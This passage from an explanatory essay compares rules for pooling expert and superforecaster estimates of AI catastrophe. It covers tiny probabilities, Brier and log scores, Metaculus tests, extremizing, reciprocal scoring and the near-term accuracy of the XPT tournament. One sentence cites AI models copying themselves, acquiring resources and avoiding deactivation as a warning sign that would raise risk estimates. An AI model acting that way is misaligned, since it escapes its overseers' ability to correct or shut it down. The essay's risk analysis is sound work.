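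On ESPAI's five-outcome question, about a fifth of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability between 5% and just under 10%. If all of them meant something tiny, the median would drop below 5%, but the mean would fall only from 9% to about 8%, and 38% of respondents would still have given 10% or more. Critics would have to show that answers of 10%, 20% and 50% are also misstatements to cast doubt on the finding that many researchers see a substantial risk.

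Misstated answers at the low end matter more for the geometric mean of odds. If a tenth of all respondents typed 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would cut the pooled odds by about 60%.

### Telling tiny probabilities apart

An answer of one in a million is informative only if the person would have answered differently had the risk been one in a thousand or one in a billion. Morris explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give these events too much weight when asked to think about them. Asking about a risk can therefore change how likely people say it is.

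Some supporters of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should avoid poorly understood dangers, argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. In pooling, this means clipping answers at one in 100,000, which would raise the geometric mean of odds for the nine original answers from 1.3% to 1.7%. It also gives a principled way to choose a floor, by setting it where forecasters stop being able to tell probabilities apart. In a reply to Morris, Stan Pinsent objected that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, so raising the low answers may worsen an existing error.

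There is good evidence that forecasters can make fine distinctions at higher probabilities. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, a study co-authored by Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College found that rounding forecasts can make them less accurate, and that precision helped most when the probabilities were very small. But Friedman's example was the difference between 5% and 2%, both far above one in a million.

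Answers of around one in a thousand also seem to depend on evidence. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said the sceptics' estimates would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance to a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years. People who meant "never" by 0.1% would be unlikely to answer like this.

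Nobody has comparable evidence for answers of one in a million. Confirming that such forecasts are accurate would take millions of them, but exposing overconfidence should take fewer. If events that forecasters put at one in a million happened one time in a thousand, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 independent forecasts was for an event that happened. If the forecasters were right, the chance would be 0.3%.

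Morris set out plans to check whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. The institute was also testing new ways to ask for such forecasts. Morris suggested that one way might be to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. A year later, Karger still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. When the institute reviewed the tournament's first 38 resolved questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its coming work.

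## Which rule has predicted best on questions with known outcomes

Forecasters have answered many questions about elections, wars and technology whose outcomes we now know. Analysts can pool those answers using different rules and check which rule's forecasts were closest to the outcomes. If one rule were often much more accurate than the others, that would be a good reason to use it for AI risk too.

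### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared error described earlier, averaged over all the questions. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, also averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better for both.

Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 1% chance of falling this year, and it falls. The forecast was 0.99 away from the outcome, so the Brier penalty is 0.99², or 0.98. The log penalty is −ln(0.01), or 4.61. If the government survives, the penalties are 0.0001 and 0.01.

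| Forecast | Brier penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Log penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 13.82 | almost 0 | 0.000001 |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, and a forecaster who gives a 1% probability to an event that then happens already receives nearly that much. Giving one in a million instead would add only 0.02. The log penalty has no limit and grows by 2.3 each time the forecaster makes the probability ten times smaller, so confident mistakes dominate a log score but not a Brier score.

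*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the mean's guarantee under squared error, described earlier, also holds for the log score. But the guarantee only compares the mean with a typical forecaster, so ranking it against other pooling rules requires real data.

### Trivia and geopolitics

In 1978 David Seaver tested pooling rules on eleven groups of four people, using 100 general-knowledge questions. The mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well, which is unsurprising because the individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules seldom differ much.

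*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The formula averages the log-odds and then extremizes the result. It beat several widely used rules. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, these included the mean and the median, on the Brier score. Sevilla reports that the geometric mean of odds, without extremizing, also beat the mean and the median.

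This is the best-known evidence for averaging log-odds, but 69 events is a small sample. Adding a thousand forecasters makes each pooled forecast steadier but doesn't add outcomes to check it against. Satopää and colleagues also chose their extremizing factor to fit the same events. Fitting only one number limited the risk of overfitting, but the factor may still not suit other events.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* also found that averaged probabilities matched events better after extremizing. One of its two reasons for extremizing, random error near the ends of the probability scale, doesn't affect the median. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting a fault in the mean, a correction that someone who publishes a median doesn't need.

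### 899 questions on Metaculus

The largest comparison uses Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. Simon M wrote a script that pooled the forecasts on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions. A typical question had 78 forecasters. Sevilla adapted the script for *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* and ran it on 899 questions. Each rule appears twice in the results, once with all forecasters weighted equally and once with recent forecasts weighted more heavily.

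| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

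Of the three plain rules, the geometric mean of odds scores best in every column and the mean scores worst. The differences are small. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds gets the same log score as a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 66.4% every time, and the mean gets the same score as one who gave it 64.5%. Sevilla gives no margins of error for these differences.

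Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds. An analyst with limited time would gain more from identifying outdated forecasts than from choosing between formulas.

In Simon M's original test, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities narrowly beat the geometric mean of odds. The raw-probability rule is inconsistent, as explained earlier, but its lower results partly offset Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate how often events would happen. Sevilla suggested it as a correction for groups with this tendency. When Sevilla later reran the test, the rule no longer came out ahead, and Sevilla withdrew the advice.

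### An extremizing factor chosen afterwards

Simon M first tried extremizing by a factor of 2.5, which made the log score worse. Sevilla then tried 1.5, and the extremized forecast beat all the others. Simon M wasn't persuaded, because someone who already knows the outcomes can always find a factor that would have helped, unless the group is perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so a factor that suited the old questions could be too strong for new ones.

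Simon M also tested a rule that always used the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions. Over the last 200 or so questions, it did almost exactly as well as the median or the plain geometric mean of odds.

Sevilla responded by using a factor from theory, Neyman and Roughgarden's 1.73, which nobody had fitted to Metaculus. With equal weights, it gave scores of 0.126 and 0.393, almost the same as the fitted factor. Extremizing away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", did better, at 0.120 and 0.377. But nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, as Sevilla acknowledges, and there is no such share for AI catastrophes.

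*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) helps to explain why no single extremizing factor works everywhere. If two forecasters hold separate evidence and each exaggerates their log-odds by a factor of *k*, the right extremizing factor is 2/*k*. It is 2 if neither exaggerates and 1 if both double their log-odds. If both quadruple them, it is 0.5, which pulls the pooled figure towards 50%. Researchers can estimate *k* from hundreds of known outcomes on Metaculus, but they have no outcomes from which to estimate it for AI catastrophe.

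Underconfidence may also explain part of the success of the geometric mean of odds. This rule usually gives a probability further from 50% than the mean does, so it partly corrects a group that isn't confident enough. The table supports this explanation, since extremizing shrinks the gap between the two rules' equal-weight log scores from 0.029 to 0.008. But the explanation isn't complete, because the geometric mean of odds still had a lower Brier score (0.090) than the median (0.091) and the mean (0.094) in a later check on 330 more recent questions, when the forecasters were better calibrated.

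### From Metaculus to human extinction

The evidence that the geometric mean of odds predicts well comes from data without the extreme answers that affect it most and that make pooling difficult in AI risk. The Metaculus script handled only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so no forecaster in the data could give a probability of one in a million. In the XPT, about one in twenty of the non-zero answers on extinction from AI were below one in a million.

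One reader asked for a separate comparison of the rules on questions where forecasters strongly disagreed, since the choice of rule matters most there, but the published table combines all 899 questions. Metaculus forecasters can see the community's forecast and revise their own while a question is open, whereas ESPAI respondents answered once, alone, in a few minutes.

Newer tests pool forecasts from language models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) covers the mean, the median, the log-odds mean and the harmonic mean, which gives low answers even more influence. For every rule, it sets the result to 50% if a set of forecasts contains both 0% and 100%. This is reasonable for two models that contradict each other, but ESPAI respondents gave both answers, so it would put the chance of extinction at 50% whatever the other 1,300 or so people had said. Language models also tend to agree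 more than people do, as they did in Kauk's survey, so the choice of rule matters less for them.

A larger obstacle is that analysts need many outcomes to compare probabilities of 1% and 10%. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of unrelated disasters, and another gives each a 10% chance. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by a factor of 1.1 (0.99/0.90), so it would take 32 in a row to favour it by 20 to 1. Human extinction by AI can provide at most one outcome. If humanity survives, that will favour ESPAI's median of 5% over its mean of 16.2% by a factor of only 1.13.

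Even that small amount of evidence would be one-sided. People can score a forecast of human extinction only if extinction hasn't happened, and then the lowest probability always gets the best score. Every such test would therefore favor rules that produce low probabilities.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

When the outcome isn't available, researchers can score forecasters against other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that can't see each other's answers. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and be accurate do best by working out the right answer themselves.

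In an experiment on questions with real outcomes, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some people to predict other forecasters' answers and others to predict the events themselves. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group that had no reason to expect scoring. In a second study, superforecasters used the first method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, which nobody can observe directly.

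The method can fail if forecasters settle for an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without doing any work, and none of them could gain by changing their answer. Agreeing on zero stops being stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the work properly and they all expect careful work to lead to the same number.

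That second condition is hard to meet for AI catastrophe. The XPT used reciprocal scoring, and its participants worked on the questions for months, yet the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. A forecaster who knows this can't expect all careful thinkers to reach the same answer.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage honest disagreement. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, scores best by writing 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that this shouldn't happen if the other team has a strong record, because forecasters then have no reason to expect it to be biased. They also argue that forecasters needn't withhold private information, because someone on the other team will probably have found it too. If each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all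 50 miss it is 0.5%. But a team with a good record on elections and epidemics could still share a bias about AI.

XPT participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They may have been better forecasters in general, or they may have found the task easier because their own views were closer to the middle of the group. In the second case, the result would provide little evidence about the risk itself. A reader of the announcement noted that some forecasters with excellent records elsewhere give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but the reader gave only a few examples, which were far from a random sample.

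Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this kind of scoring as a supplement to scoring on real outcomes in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue it would be worth using even if it improved only forecasts for the next one to five years, which is a more modest aim than finding the right probability of extinction by 2100.

### The first XPT questions to resolve

The XPT also asked short-range questions that researchers can now score against known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament had 172 questions, and the next large group resolves in 2030.

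Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the tournament. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The comparison between superforecasters and experts is less certain because about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may not be typical of those who signed up.

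Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts, but it doesn't help to choose a rule, because the median wasn't compared with the mean or the geometric mean of odds. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median beat the first formula, but not that it beat the second.

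The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, although the Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that this accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. An analyst who gave more weight to the most accurate participants would therefore have no clear reason to expect a higher or lower probability of extinction from AI.

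### When most people are wrong in the same direction

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
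|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

No pooling rule could have made the Olympiad forecast accurate. The mean and the median of the two groups' figures are both 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 4.5%. All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest answers, so if nearly everyone's answer is too low, the pooled figure is too low as well. Extremizing the 4.5% by a factor of 1.5 would have lowered it to 1.0%, even further from what happened.

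*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of pooling on bias, information and noise. Averaging reduces random noise but not a shared bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. Averaging log-odds doesn't remove it either, because if everyone's odds are half what they should be, the geometric mean of those odds is too.

Reciprocal scoring would have made this error harder to spot. Someone who gave AI a 50% chance of Olympiad gold would have scored badly for being so far from everyone else. They would have looked like an outlier to trim until the outcome showed that their forecast was better.

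The superforecasters' four misses are better counted as one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, because the same advances in language models raised the scores on all four questions. If the questions were unrelated, the chance of all four outcomes under the superforecasters' forecasts would be about 1 in 32,000. Because the questions are closely related, that figure overstates the evidence against them.

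The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so an analyst can't simply assume that forecasters underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

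### A mathematical milestone 24 years early

A similar surprise followed an ESPAI forecast. In 2023, the survey's pooled forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem by about 2050. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

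A forecast that gives an event an even chance of happening by 2050 allows for it happening much sooner. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a 50% chance over 27 years would mean about 2.5% a year, or 7.4% over the first three years, though the real forecast probably put less weight on the early years. Among forty unrelated milestones with such forecasts, about three should arrive within three years even if every forecast is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who picks out one of these milestones because it arrived early will therefore find a forecast that looks wrong.

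Still, the result should lower our trust in that forecast. Suppose a rival had given the milestone a 50% chance within three years. The outcome was almost seven times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the constant-rate one. Someone who had given the rival a 10% chance of being right, and the survey a 90% chance, should now raise the 10% to about 43%.

A fair test would include every milestone in the survey, even those not yet reached, and compare the number reached with the number the forecasts implied. Even if it clearly showed that researchers had underestimated the speed of AI progress, we couldn't derive a corrected probability of extinction from it. Someone whose low estimate depended on powerful AI being decades away should raise it, but someone who expected such systems soon and thought people could control them would learn little from a milestone arriving early.
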